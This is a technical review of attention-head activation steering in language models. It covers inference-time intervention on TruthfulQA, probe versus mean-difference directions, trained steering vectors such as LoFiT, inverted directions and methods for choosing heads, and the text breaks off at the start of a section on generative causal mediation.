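# Steering Attention Heads Toward Target Directions: Methods, Strength, Scope and Effects on Alignment and Output Quality

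## What an attention head contributes and where it can be changed

Attention-head steering changes what a language model writes without retraining it. While the model runs, added code shifts the vectors that some of its attention heads compute along a direction associated with a trait such as truthfulness, flattery or readiness to refuse. The weights don't change, so removing the code restores the original model. *From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) compares steering with two older ways of adapting a model. Fine-tuning changes the weights and prompting changes the input, whereas steering changes the activations, the intermediate vectors computed between input and output. An early steering method for attention heads, inference-time intervention, drew more truthful answers from the LLaMA models (Li, Patel and colleagues, 2023, *Inference-Time Intervention*).

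### From tokens to a prediction

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software running the model picks one, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again.

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer first turns each token into a vector, typically of several thousand numbers, and passes it through a stack of layers. Each layer has two parts: a set of attention heads that work in parallel, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each token separately. Each part adds its output to the vector it receives, and the running total at each token is called the residual stream. After the last layer, one more matrix turns the residual stream into a score for every token in the vocabulary, and the softmax function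 turns the scores into probabilities.

Because each head and MLP adds its output to the residual stream, *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues, 2024) expresses the final scores as a sum with one term for each head, one for each MLP and one for the original token. This is slightly simplified, because models also normalise the stream before each part, which makes the terms depend on each other, and a head affects the output through later layers as well as directly.

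### The output of one head

Attention heads are the part of a transformer that moves information between tokens. At every token, a head multiplies the residual stream by three matrices to get three shorter vectors, a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the current token's query with the key of each token up to and including the current one, divides by a constant, and applies the softmax. The results are the attention weights, positive numbers that sum to one. The head output at token $t$ is the average of the values under those weights:

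$$o_i(t) = \sum_{s \le t} a_i(t,s)\, v_i(s)$$

Here $i$ numbers the head, $a_i(t,s)$ is the weight that token $t$ gives to token $s$, and $v_i(s)$ is the value at $s$. The head output is short, often 64 or 128 numbers, so the model has to map it into the much wider residual stream. The output projection does this. Descriptions of the transformer usually stack the outputs of all the heads in a layer and multiply the stack by one large matrix, but Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, pointed out that one can cut the matrix into a slice $W_i$ for each head and get the same result. With $x$ for the residual stream entering the layer and $H$ for the number of heads, the attention update is

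$$x' = x + \sum_{i=1}^{H} W_i\, o_i$$

and the MLP then makes its own addition to $x'$. Steering acts on $o_i$, after the head has averaged the values and before the slice $W_i$. Adding a vector $\delta_i$ to each head in a chosen set $S$ gives

$$x' = x + \sum_{i=1}^{H} W_i\, o_i + \sum_{i \in S} W_i\, \delta_i$$

Changing one head's output does not affect the other heads in the same layer or that layer's attention weights, which the model has already computed. Later layers take the altered residual stream as input, so the change can affect much of what they compute, including their attention weights.

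If $\delta_i$ is the same for every input, the last sum is a constant vector. Li and colleagues note that this vector can be stored in the bias term of the output projection, which adds almost no computation. A fixed shift on heads is therefore also a shift of the residual stream, but only by vectors that the chosen slices can produce. The change can't be stored in the bias this way if it depends on the head's own output.

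Some newer models use *gated* attention, which multiplies head outputs by an extra factor. *Gated Attention for Large Language Models* (2025) explores several variants. In the form that *Small Initialization Matters for Large Language Models* (2026) uses, the factor lies between 0 and 1, depends on the layer's input and is applied just before the output projection. The gate scales down a shift added before it along with the head's output, but a shift added after the gate reaches the output projection at full strength. Experimenters therefore have to specify where they add the shift relative to the gate, since both locations are "before the output projection".

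### Heads that share keys and values

In the original design, every head has its own queries, keys and values. This slows text generation, because at each step the hardware must load the stored keys and values of all earlier tokens. To reduce this load, Ainslie, Lee-Thorp and colleagues (2023), in *GQA*, proposed grouped-query attention, in which the heads in each group keep separate queries but share one set of keys and one set of values. In their tests on the model T5 XXL, using eight groups cut the time per sample from 1.51 to 0.28 seconds, and the average score over seven datasets fell from 47.2 to 47.1.

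The design has since become the norm. LLM Architecture Gallery's online catalogue, *Attention Mechanism Distribution*, has 138 model entries. Of these, 96 use grouped-query attention or a close variant, and only 4 use the original scheme. Most of the rest use multi-head latent attention, which stores keys and values in compressed form.

In grouped-query attention, each query head still forms its own weighted average and has its own slice of the output projection, as the formulas in *TransMLA* (2025) show. One can therefore steer a single head without changing the others in its group, but editing a shared key or value affects every head that uses it.

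### Reading a direction and writing to it

Steering relies on the idea that models represent many traits as directions. For example, one head's outputs on many true answers and many false ones may form two groups separated along some line in the head's output space. A unit vector $u$ along that line is a target direction. Ostermann and colleagues call the general claim the linear representation hypothesis, and argue that steering needs only a weak version of it, in which the structure can be approximate and local as long as moving along the direction has a predictable effect.

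The projection of a head output $o$ on the target direction $u$ is the dot product $u \cdot o$, a single number that measures how much of the output lies along $u$. Adding a multiple of $u$ to the output changes this number. For example, in two dimensions, if $u = (0.6, 0.8)$ and $o = (2, 1)$, the projection is $1.2 + 0.8 = 2$. Adding $3u$ changes the output to $(3.8, 3.4)$, whose projection is 5.

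A probe is a simple classifier, trained on labelled examples, that predicts a property from activations. Li and colleagues trained one probe for each head, of the form $\mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot o)$, where $\theta$ is a learned vector and the output is the probability that the answer is true.

The direction that best classifies activations is generally not the best direction for steering them. Suppose each activation consists of two numbers. True and false answers differ by one unit on average in the first number and not at all in the second, and within each class the two numbers have equal variance and a correlation of 0.8. The best linear classifier subtracts 0.8 times the second number from the first, because this cancels noise that the two share. Steering along the classifier's direction would therefore also lower the second number, although its average is the same for true and false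 answers. Steering along the difference between the two class averages would change only the first number.

In *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, Sadeghi and Becker (2026) tested this in the residual stream of three models. They built a continuous family of directions from a noise-cancelling classifier to the plain mean difference, and compared them at strengths that disturbed unrelated text equally. For truthfulness and sentiment, the best direction for steering was closer to the mean difference than the best direction for probing in 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept.

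The same dissociation between probing and steering had already appeared in attention heads. Li and colleagues measured how often LLaMA-7B's answers were both truthful and informative. The rate was 30.5% without steering, 34.8% when they steered heads along the probe's direction and 42.3% when they used the mean difference. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) calls this result the earliest form of the dissociation. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a model can carry information about a variable that plays no causal part in its outputs, so some readable directions may not steer it at all.

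### Three places to intervene

Most steering research adds a vector to the residual stream at a chosen layer, and the addition then enters the queries, keys, values and MLP inputs of every later layer. Shifting a head's output also changes the stream, but the shift is applied to one component's contribution, whereas the stream at that layer already mixes the contributions of all earlier ones. In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) suspect that strong residual-stream steering tends to produce incoherent text because of this mixing, and that the added vector amplifies material unrelated to the target trait.

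Other work changes a head's attention weights, which set how much the head draws on each token, usually to make the model give more weight to a marked part of the prompt. *Instruction Following by Principled Boosting Attention of Large Language Models* (2025) describes several methods that adjust the attention scores so that instructions count for more. Researchers call this approach "attention steering", which is easy to confuse with attention-head steering.

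Attention weights can also be changed indirectly, through the queries or keys. *Don't Lose Focus* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) shows that adding a vector $\lambda r$ to a query changes the score for each earlier token by $\lambda\, r \cdot k / \sqrt{d}$, where $k$ is that token's key and $d$ is the key's dimension. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax output unchanged, so the added vector affects attention only where keys differ along $r$. In the paper's experiments, it often drew attention away from tokens that the model needed for reasoning and retrieval.

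Editing a head's values is sometimes equivalent to editing its output. Adding one constant vector to the values at every token moves the head output by exactly that vector, because the attention weights sum to one. *PRISM-Δ* (Ge, Liu and colleagues, 2026) separates a routing channel, the keys, from a content channel, the values, and edits both only at highlighted tokens. The size of the effect from its value edits therefore depends on how much attention weight those tokens receive.

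From here on, attention-head steering means changing head outputs. Much of the relevant evidence comes from studies of the residual stream, so applying it to heads requires some caution.

### Why work on single heads

LLaMA-7B has 1,024 attention heads, 32 in each of its 32 layers, and larger models have several thousand. Most heads seem to have little to do with any given trait. When Li and colleagues trained a probe for truthfulness on each head in LLaMA-7B, many of the probes did no better than chance, while the best reached 83.3% accuracy. A single probe using all the heads at once reached 84.4%, so the best head alone held nearly all the information about truthfulness that a linear classifier could find. They gave this concentration as their reason for steering heads, since leaving out the irrelevant ones disturbs the model less.

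In each of two models with seven to eight billion parameters, Izawa and colleagues traced control of persona and style to just three heads in one layer.

Steering individual heads may also separate behaviours that steering the residual stream changes together. In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), mere compliance and agreement on the facts occupied distinct subspaces of the residual stream, but adding a simple vector could not shift one without the other. The paper leaves open whether steering individual heads would do better. A high probe score would not settle this, because it shows only that a head's output carries information about a trait, not that the head produces the behaviour. Researchers can test for causation with methods such as activation patching, which copies a head's output from one run of the model into another.

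### Two senses of alignment

"Alignment" has two meanings in this literature. The first is geometric and describes how closely an activation agrees with a target direction or with the activations of a well-behaved model. This report calls a number that measures such agreement an internal alignment measure. The second is aligned behaviour, which means that a model writes honestly, does not flatter and refuses what it should refuse.

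A head's output is easy to align with a target direction $u$, because adding $\alpha u$ raises its projection on $u$ by exactly $\alpha$. But the text changes as intended only if the rest of the model responds in the right way.

Shafran and Geva (2026), in *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment*, break that response into parts. Let $v$ be a small steering vector, $J$ the matrix that converts a small change in the activation into a change in the vocabulary scores, and $r$ a list that marks the tokens expressing a concept. To a first approximation, the total probability of those tokens changes by

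$$\sigma_p(Jv)\;\cdot\;\sigma_p(r)\;\cdot\;\mathrm{Corr}_p(r, Jv)$$

where the standard deviations $\sigma_p$ and the correlation weight each token by its current probability. The first factor, capacity, is large if movement along $v$ reaches the output at all. Responsiveness, the second, is small when the concept's tokens have almost no chance of appearing: a refusal direction will do little in the middle of a sum, where "cannot" is not a plausible next word. The correlation says whether the change favours the concept's tokens or others, and the authors call it alignment, in a version of the geometric sense that varies with the context.

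They measured these factors for 50 concepts in four model families, steering whole layers. Low capacity cut the effect by 84% and low responsiveness by 95%. When alignment was low, steering toward a concept could suppress it. The derivation should also hold for heads, with the slice $W_i$ applied before $J$, but they did not measure that case.

Even when steering changes a model's words as intended, the model may still not behave well. Li and colleagues observe that a model could earn a perfect truthfulness score by answering every question with "no comment".

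## The basic procedure, from labelled examples to a steered answer

Inference-time intervention (ITI), which Li and colleagues introduced in 2023, set the pattern for later work on steering attention heads. *REAL* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes the general recipe in three steps: choose the heads linked to a behaviour, compute a vector for each one from its activations, and add the vectors to the heads' outputs as the model writes. This procedure has changed much less than the models it is used on. ITI's original results are dated, since they come from LLaMA-7B and two models built on it, all from 2023. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (Torop, Masoomi and Dy, 2026) reports that on other models and traits, ITI sometimes more than doubled the unsteered score and sometimes lowered it.

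### Labelled examples and probes

ITI starts from examples with and without the trait. For truthfulness, Li and colleagues used TruthfulQA, a test with 38 categories and 817 questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions. Each question has, on average, 3.2 true and 4.1 false reference answers. Pairing every question with each of its answers gave 5,918 pairs, each labelled true or false.

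They ran each pair through LLaMA-7B and recorded the output of all 1,024 heads at the last token of the answer, where a head can draw on the whole question and answer. At this stage the model processes existing answers instead of generating its own, so the recordings show how its heads respond to true and false text. The heads may behave differently when the model is about to make a mistake itself.

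Each head now has its own dataset of short, labelled vectors. Li and colleagues trained a probe for each head on a random 80% of the data and measured its accuracy on the other 20%. The best head, the eighteenth in the fourteenth layer, reached the 83.3% mentioned earlier. They ranked the heads by this accuracy and kept the top 48, fewer than 5% of the total.

A second probe, trained on the same head's outputs but constrained to a direction at right angles to the first probe's, still did better than chance. Information about truth in that head therefore spans several dimensions, and a single target direction captures only part of it.

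### The shift

Each chosen head $i$ needs a target direction $u_i$ and a standard deviation $\sigma_i$, which measures how much the head's projections on $u_i$ vary across the labelled examples. While the model writes its answer, the steering code changes the head output to

$$o_i(t) + \alpha\,\sigma_i\,u_i$$

and repeats this for every new token until the answer is complete. Li and colleagues write $\theta$ for the direction, so later papers often refer to the added term as $\alpha\sigma\theta$. It is a fixed shift: the same vector goes in whatever the question and whatever the head has computed.

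The factor $\sigma_i$ allows the same strength $\alpha$ to be used for all heads. *COMPASS* (2026), which uses the same formula to steer heads toward correct answers, notes that activations differ in scale across heads, so a fixed-length shift would be large for some and trivial for others. Because the formula includes $\sigma_i$, $\alpha$ is measured in standard deviations. In the earlier two-dimensional example, adding $3u$ to the head output corresponds to $\alpha = 15$ if the head's $\sigma$ is 0.2.

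After trying a range of values, Li and colleagues settled on 48 heads and $\alpha = 15$, which shifts each head's output by 15 standard deviations. If the true and false examples form two bell-shaped groups of equal spread, a probe accuracy of 83.3% implies that the group averages lie about 1.4 of these standard deviations apart. The shift is then more than ten times the average difference between a true and a false answer. It moves the head's output far outside the range in the training examples, so ITI does not turn the activations of a false answer into those of a typical true one.

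Even a shift of 20 standard deviations along random directions hardly altered LLaMA-7B's behaviour. Li and colleagues suggest that disturbing one head has little effect on fluency or knowledge, but that shifting dozens of heads in directions chosen for the same purpose can together change something as general as truthfulness.

### Storing the shift as a bias

A fixed shift costs almost nothing to run. As shown earlier, adding a vector $\delta_i$ to a head's output adds $W_i\,\delta_i$ to the residual stream. In ITI, $\delta_i = \alpha\sigma_i u_i$, which is known before the model sees any input, so the set $S$ of steered heads in a layer adds one constant vector:

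$$b = \alpha \sum_{i \in S} \sigma_i\, W_i\, u_i$$

One can compute $b$ once and store it as the bias of the layer's output projection. In LLaMA-7B, $b$ has 4,096 numbers, so a steered layer performs 4,096 extra additions per token, while the output projection takes nearly 17 million multiplications. Steering more heads in the layer changes the values in $b$ but not its length. Even with steering in all 32 layers, the intervention stores about 131,000 numbers. Li and colleagues released a version of the LLaMA 2 chat model edited this way, and it runs without any steering code.

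Since $b$ is proportional to $\alpha$, changing the strength only requires rescaling one vector per layer. The stored bias acts at every token, including those of the user's question, so it matches steering code only if that code also shifts every token.

### How the answers are scored

TruthfulQA scores written answers for truthfulness and informativeness. Human judges are expensive, so Li and colleagues followed the usual practice of the time and used two fine-tuned GPT-3 models, one for each score. They also checked answers by hand, without knowing which came from the steered model, and found that these models slightly overestimated truthfulness and underestimated informativeness.

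The paper's main metric, true\*informative, multiplies the two scores. A model that always answers "I have no comment" scores zero for informativeness and therefore zero overall, so the metric does not reward this kind of evasion. Because the metric is a product of two averages, it only approximates the share of answers that are both true and informative.

The standard TruthfulQA prompt gives the model an evasive reply from the start. It instructs the model to say "I have no comment" unless it is completely certain, and includes an example of this reply to a question about the square root of a banana.

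### Which direction to use

Li and colleagues compared four ways of getting a direction for each head, with the strength tuned separately for each.

One possible direction is the probe's weight vector $\theta$. The probe estimates the probability $p = \mathrm{sigmoid}(\theta \cdot o)$ that an answer is true, and the gradient of $\log p$ with respect to the head output $o$ is $(1-p)\,\theta$, so moving $o$ along $\theta$ raises the probe's estimate fastest. But the probe isn't part of the model, and later layers may use other features of the head's output.

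The difference of class means can be computed without a classifier. It is the head's average output over the true answers minus its average output over the false answers, scaled to length one. Li and colleagues call steering along this direction "mass mean shift".

Contrast-consistent search (CCS) is an unsupervised method. It takes unlabelled pairs of answers, one true and one false, and searches for a direction that classifies the two as opposites in a logically consistent way. CCS doesn't determine which end of the direction means "true", so Li and colleagues used the labels to decide. They also used random directions as a control.

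| Direction | Best α | True\*informative (%) | True (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0.00 |
| Random | 20 | 31.2 | 32.3 | 0.02 |
| CCS | 5 | 33.4 | 34.7 | 0.06 |
| Probe weights | 15 | 34.8 | 36.3 | 0.06 |
| Difference of class means | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

The last column measures side effects using Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much steering changes the model's next-token probabilities on ordinary web text. It is zero if the probabilities stay the same.

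The difference of means has a clear lead of 7.5 points, but the comparison has two weaknesses. First, its result varied between runs. An appendix gives a standard deviation of 0.0495 over five runs. The column is labelled as a percentage, but one question is worth 0.12 percentage points, so the figures make sense only as fractions. The standard deviation would then be about five points. Second, the difference-of-means direction disturbed unrelated text more than four times as much as the probe's direction, so part of its lead might come from stronger steering.

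*Adaptive Activation Steering* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) repeated the comparison on the heads of LLaMA-7B and found the same ranking: 23.7 for random directions, 25.7 for CCS, 27.6 for the probe and 29.9 for the difference of means. The unsteered model scored 23.1, against 30.5 in Li and colleagues' paper, so scores from the two papers are not comparable. The difference of means led the probe by 2.3 points, a smaller lead than Li and colleagues found, and again had a higher KL divergence, 0.79 against 0.27.

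Sadeghi and Becker steered whole layers and compared directions at equal side effects, which removes the second weakness. For truthfulness, the direction that worked best as a probe moved the model's preference for true answers only 21% to 64% as much as the difference of means did. But it was a much better classifier across truthfulness and sentiment, ranking a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference of means.

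### Why the better classifier steers less

The earlier example, in which the best classifier cancelled noise that two numbers shared, follows from a general formula. Let $\Delta$ be the difference of the class means and $\Sigma$ the covariance within each class, which records how the numbers in an activation vary together when the label stays the same. If both classes are bell-shaped with this covariance, the best linear classifier has weights

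$$w = \Sigma^{-1}\Delta$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1}$ does the cancelling, and it generally turns $w$ away from $\Delta$. To recover $\Delta$, one multiplies $w$ by the covariance of all the activations together. With a share $\pi$ of positive examples, this total covariance is $\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\Delta^\top$, and

$$\left(\Sigma + \pi(1-\pi)\Delta\Delta^\top\right) w = \left(1 + \pi(1-\pi)\,\Delta^\top\Sigma^{-1}\Delta\right)\Delta$$

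The bracket on the right is a single number, so the result points along $\Delta$. The difference of means is therefore the pattern of activity that the classifier detects using the filter $w$.

Sadeghi and Becker turned this into a rough prediction by assuming that only the part of a push that lies along $\Delta$ changes the behaviour. The directions at the probe end of their family had a cosine similarity with $\Delta$ of 0.25 to 0.46, so only 25% to 46% of the length of a push along them lies along $\Delta$. At equal side effects, the push along these directions could be only 1.3 to 1.5 times as strong, which doesn't make up for the loss. For truthfulness, they predicted about a third of the effect of the difference of means, and measured 21% in LLaMA, 25% in Qwen and 64% in Gemma.

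The difference of means is not always the best choice. For sentiment, directions partway between it and the classifier's direction steered 27% to 56% more strongly in the main experiment. Most of this advantage disappeared when the researchers computed the directions from the same kind of text they steered, so it is a weak reason to prefer a mixture.

The choice between the classifier's direction and the difference of means sometimes hardly matters. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared the two directions in whole layers and found average cosine similarities of 0.98 or more for compassion in two models. For honesty, the similarity was 0.94 in Llama and 0.80 in Qwen, where the positive and negative examples overlapped more. The paper suggests that the classifier may be preferable in such cases because it is built to separate the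 classes. In the ITI experiments, however, Li and colleagues found that the difference of means steered better, although true and false answers overlapped heavily even in their best head.

Some steering methods instead take their direction from principal component analysis, which finds the line along which a set of activations varies most. *A Unified Understanding and Evaluation of Steering Methods* (2025), which is not specific to heads, found that the difference of means worked better for most of the behaviours it tested. In its example of corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, the principal component was nearly at right angles to the line separating positive from negative examples, so the largest source of variation in the activations had little to do with the trait.

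### Results and costs in 2023

Li and colleagues' main results cover LLaMA-7B and two versions of it fine-tuned to follow instructions, Alpaca and Vicuna.

| Model | True\*informative (%) | True (%) | KL divergence | Questions available for finding heads and directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 30.5 → 43.5 | 31.6 → 49.1 | 0.40 | 5% |
| Alpaca | 32.5 → 65.1 | 32.7 → 66.6 | 0.61 | half at a time |
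| Vicuna | 51.5 → 74.0 | 55.6 → 88.6 | 1.41 | half at a time |

The last column matters because the paper's tables follow different protocols. For Alpaca and Vicuna, and in the comparison of directions, Li and colleagues used two-fold cross-validation, finding heads and directions on one half of the questions, testing on the other, and then swapping the halves. The 43.5 for LLaMA-7B comes from a separate comparison with other training methods, in which each method got only 5% of the questions. ITI with the same kind of direction therefore scores 43.5 in one table and 42.3 in another, and the difference doesn't show which set-up is better.

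The two halves together cover all 817 questions, including the 81 that Li and colleagues used to choose the strength and the number of heads. They never derived the directions from the questions under test, but they chose these two settings partly using those questions.

Vicuna reached the highest truth score, but its informativeness and loss on web text worsened the most. Its informativeness, calculated by dividing the combined score by the truth score, fell from about 93% to 84%. Its loss rose from 2.63 to 3.36. If the loss is in natural logarithms, as is usual, the steered model gave the actual next token about half the probability that the unsteered model did, on a geometric average. Alpaca's informativeness barely changed, from 99% to 98%, and its loss rose from 2.56 to 2.92.

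As the strength $\alpha$ grows, LLaMA-7B answers "I have no comment" to more questions. Truthfulness keeps improving, but the combined score rises and then falls. Li and colleagues leave the choice of $\alpha$ to the user, who may care more about avoiding falsehoods or more about getting an answer.

When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the unsteered model answered that you would have seven years of bad luck, and the steered model answered that the pieces would break. Across 22 questions about superstitions, steering changed eight answers from false to true and none from true to false. One of the eight, that stepping on cracks in the pavement may break your leg, is true only on a lenient reading.

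In the paper that introduced ITI, putting example questions and answers in the prompt worked better than ITI alone. The examples raised LLaMA-7B's score to 49.5, and adding ITI raised it to 51.4. Wang and colleagues also found that examples in the prompt beat ITI, by 39.5 to 28.6, but combining the two brought no gain in their test. ITI's advantage over prompting was that it didn't lengthen every prompt. Fine-tuning all of the model's weights reached 36.1, below ITI, although it left the predictions on web text almost unchanged, with a KL divergence of 0.01.

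Li and colleagues also applied the TruthfulQA directions, without any adjustment, to three other tests of knowledge. LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU, a broad exam in 57 subjects. On the first two, the model only had to give the true answer a higher probability than a plausible false one written by GPT-4, which is easier than producing the true answer.

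### How few examples are enough

Finding the directions took few labelled examples. As Li and colleagues increased the number of training questions, the steered model's truthfulness soon stopped improving, and the direction in the best head soon resembled the one from the full dataset. They put the minimum at about 40 samples, which appears to mean questions, since 5% of TruthfulQA is 41 questions. At more than seven answers each on average, these yield about 300 labelled pairs, which fits the "few hundred examples" in the paper's abstract.

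An average over a few hundred examples is stable partly because a head's output has few dimensions. In LLaMA-7B it has 128, compared with 4,096 in the residual stream. Li and colleagues thought this might also let unsupervised methods find the directions, but their one attempt, with CCS, recovered only a quarter of the gain.

### When the direction has the wrong sign

In some heads, adding the difference of means weakens the trait, even though it points from the negative examples to the positive ones. Torop and colleagues steered individual heads in Gemma 3 12B, Qwen 2.5 14B and Olmo 3 7B, and found such directions for all five traits they tested: corrigibility, wealth-seeking, short-sightedness, refusal and truthfulness. One head in Qwen ranked wealth-seeking examples above others 97% of the time, yet the model became steadily less wealth-seeking as they added more of the direction.

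Adding the direction always raises the projection in the steered head, and the reversal appears in later heads. When Torop and colleagues steered a normal head, later heads that also distinguished the trait shifted toward it, but when they steered an inverted head, those later heads shifted as if the trait were absent.

This suggested a test that requires no text generation. Torop and colleagues run the model on questions only, steer one head at several strengths, and record how the projections in later heads respond, relative to their normal variation. If the average response is negative, they flip the sign. On 45 normal and 45 inverted directions, the test identified the type correctly 82% of the time. They had picked these 90 to be clear cases, so accuracy may be lower for ordinary heads, and the equal numbers don't show how common inversion is.

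Flipping the suspect signs improved ITI in 27 of 30 experiments, which covered strengthening and weakening each trait in each model, with relative gains from 0.9% to 138%. Results improved in every experiment on Gemma and Olmo. All three failures were in Qwen, where the score for promoting truthfulness dropped from 0.91 to 0.86. An ordinary ITI run may therefore include heads that counteract the rest, and checking the sign takes little enough compute to do routinely.

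### Learning the vectors by training

The difference of means remains the most common choice, according to Zhan and colleagues. Recent studies still use it in settings very different from TruthfulQA. *Projective Steering of In Situ-Identified Attention Heads Improves Directional Relation Prediction* (2026) uses models that process both images and text. It calculates each head's direction by subtracting the head's average output when the answer is "right" from its average when the answer is "left", then applies that direction with a different steering rule from ITI's. *COMPASS* keeps ITI's rule but records the heads at the last token of the prompt, so its examples capture the model's state just before it answers, whereas ITI's capture its response to a finished answer.

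Wang and colleagues doubt that one direction per head is enough. They computed a separate difference of means for each TruthfulQA question and found that the differences formed clusters, which they interpret as different kinds of error. Their method trains a probe for each cluster and steers along all the resulting directions. It scored 42.3 on LLaMA-7B, against 29.9 for ITI in the same tests. The method also adjusts the steering strength for each activation, so the extra directions may not account for the whole gain.

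A more radical change is to learn the vectors by training. *LoFiT* (Yin, Ye and Durrett, 2024) froze all of a model's weights, attached an adjustable vector to each of a small set of heads, and trained only those vectors on 500 or fewer examples. For most tasks the training rewarded correct answers directly, while for TruthfulQA it taught the model to prefer true answers to false ones. The result is still a fixed shift that can be stored as a bias, but its direction is trained to improve the model's answers rather than computed from class averages.

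On TruthfulQA's multiple-choice questions, Llama 2-7B ranked a true answer first 28.4% of the time without steering, 33.4% with ITI and 58.1% with LoFiT, with both methods steering 32 heads. LoFiT also chooses its heads differently, but trained vectors on the heads that ITI would have chosen still reached 57.1%, so nearly all of the improvement over ITI came from the vectors. Training sets the vectors' lengths as well as their directions, so some of that improvement may come from a better steering strength for each head.

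Written answers improved too. GPT-4 judged them on the same two scales, and the combined score for Llama 2-7B rose from 33.1 without steering to 42.6 with ITI and 58.9 with LoFiT. Informativeness fell from 92.7% to 81.4% with ITI and to 87.5% with LoFiT. LoFiT's trained vectors therefore produced more truthful answers than ITI and reduced informativeness less.

LoFiT also did less harm than ITI on other tasks. Yin and colleagues fitted both methods to TruthfulQA, then tested the chat version of Llama 2-7B on the same three knowledge tests that Li and colleagues had used. ITI lowered accuracy on all three, by 2.3 to 3.8 points, while LoFiT stayed within 0.2 points of the original model on two and gained 1.5 on Natural Questions. But LoFiT requires a training run that sends error signals back through the whole model, whereas ITI needs only recordings and some very small classifiers.

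Zhan and colleagues list further sources of vectors. TruthFlow generates a vector for each context. To get cleaner directions, SpARE uses sparse autoencoders, networks that break activations down into many features, only a few of which are active at once. JoLA builds on LoFiT by learning, in a single training run, which heads to change and how.

Training a vector for the desired outcome does not guarantee that steering with it will work. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) trained a model with only three million parameters on a puzzle that involves combining six numbers to reach a target, with the option to go back after a wrong move. Probes predicted with increasing accuracy whether the final answer would be right, and by the end of a solution they ranked a successful attempt above a failed one about 94% of the time. The researchers then steered attention heads along three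 kinds of direction: probe weights, differences of means, and vectors trained to make a correct final answer more likely.

None of them helped reliably. In sets of 256 puzzles, the best result with the difference of means corrected five answers and spoiled four, and the trained vectors corrected five and spoiled three. Steering all 22 heads along the probe directions corrected three and spoiled seven. Changing the sign, the strength, the choice of heads or the point of intervention made no consistent difference. The model is tiny and does only one task, so the result may not carry over to large models. The task may also matter. A true answer to a TruthfulQA question often already has a fairly high probability, and steering can make it the most likely answer. Solving an arithmetic puzzle takes a different move at each step, and there may be no single direction that improves them all.

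## Choosing which heads to steer

A probe can read a trait from a head that doesn't affect the answer, because each value vector is a linear function of the normalised residual stream. Anything that earlier layers have written there can appear in a head's output, whether or not later layers respond to it. Even when a head does contribute to the answer, its slice $W_i$ may map the target direction onto something that barely affects the next token, or other heads may supply the same information. Steering such a head disturbs the model without any benefit. ITI ranks heads by how well a probe can read the trait from them, while several later methods try to rank them by their effect on the answer.

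### All heads, scattered numbers or whole heads

Li and colleagues tested whether selecting heads helps at all, using two versions of ITI. One steered all 1,024 heads of LLaMA-7B. The other used the single probe trained on all the heads at once and shifted the 6,144 individual activations with the largest coefficients, regardless of which heads they were in. That is as many activations as 48 whole heads contain. They tuned the strength separately for each version.

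| Target of steering | Best α | True\*informative (%) | True (%) | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.5 | 31.6 | 0.00 |
| All heads | 5 | 35.4 | 37.1 | 0.08 |
| Scattered numbers | 15 | 39.2 | 55.3 | 1.95 |
| Selected whole heads | 20 | 42.3 | 45.1 | 0.27 |

Scattered steering produced true answers most often, but only about 71% of its answers were informative, compared with 94% when steering whole heads. It also raised the model's loss on web text from 2.16 to 4.01. When all heads were steered, the best strength was only 5.

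Steering whole heads beat steering scattered numbers by 3.1 points, less than the spread of about five points between runs mentioned earlier. The experiment suggests that a limited set of whole heads tolerates stronger steering, but without a control using 48 random heads, it can't show that the probe picked the right ones.

### Ranking heads by what a probe can read

ITI scores each head by its probe's accuracy on held-out examples. *IDEEA* (2026) still selects heads this way, and argues that when a head's probe accuracy is near chance, its difference of means is mostly noise, so adding it degrades the model without changing the target behaviour.

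This is a good reason to leave out the worst heads, but it doesn't help much in choosing among the rest. *LocUS* (2026) plotted probe accuracy for every head in nine combinations of model and task, and found high accuracy spread broadly across heads and layers. In ITI's set-up each probe had about 1,180 held-out examples, so an accuracy near 80% has a standard error of about one point. Heads that differ by less than that are effectively tied, and which of them make the top 48 is a matter of chance. *LocUS* instead scores heads by EVR, which picks out fewer of them, and keeps those more than two standard deviations above the mean, so the number of steered heads depends on the data.

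Some properties are spread across many heads. *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)* (2026) looked for information about calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. Small neural networks trained on single heads explained at most 10% of the variance, and it took 526 of the model's 960 heads to capture 80% of the total signal. Picking only the top 48 heads would discard most of the information.

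Scoring heads with a better method than a linear probe changes their ranking a great deal. Zhan and colleagues argue that a head's output mixes features that a linear probe can't separate. They train a network that compresses each output into a short sequence of discrete codes, then fit two models of those sequences, one for examples with the trait (positive, $p_+$) and one for examples without it (negative, $p_-$). Each example $x$ gets the score $\log p_+(x) - \log p_-(x)$, and the head's score is the probability that a random positive example scores higher than a random negative one.

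In Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the top 48 heads by this measure barely overlapped with the top 48 by linear probe. Across the models tested, steering with the new method improved truthfulness over ITI by an average of 20% in relative terms. The method also steers higher-scoring heads more strongly, which may account for part of the gain. The score still measures only how readable the trait is from a head. Because the two lists barely overlap, neither can be taken as the set of heads that produce truthful answers.

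### Patching heads over whole responses

Activation patching measures influence directly. *Surgical Activation Steering via Generative Causal Mediation* (Sankaranarayanan, Zur and colleagues, 2026) introduces generative causal mediation (GCM), which extends activation patching to traits that show up over a whole response rather than in any single token, such as writing in verse.

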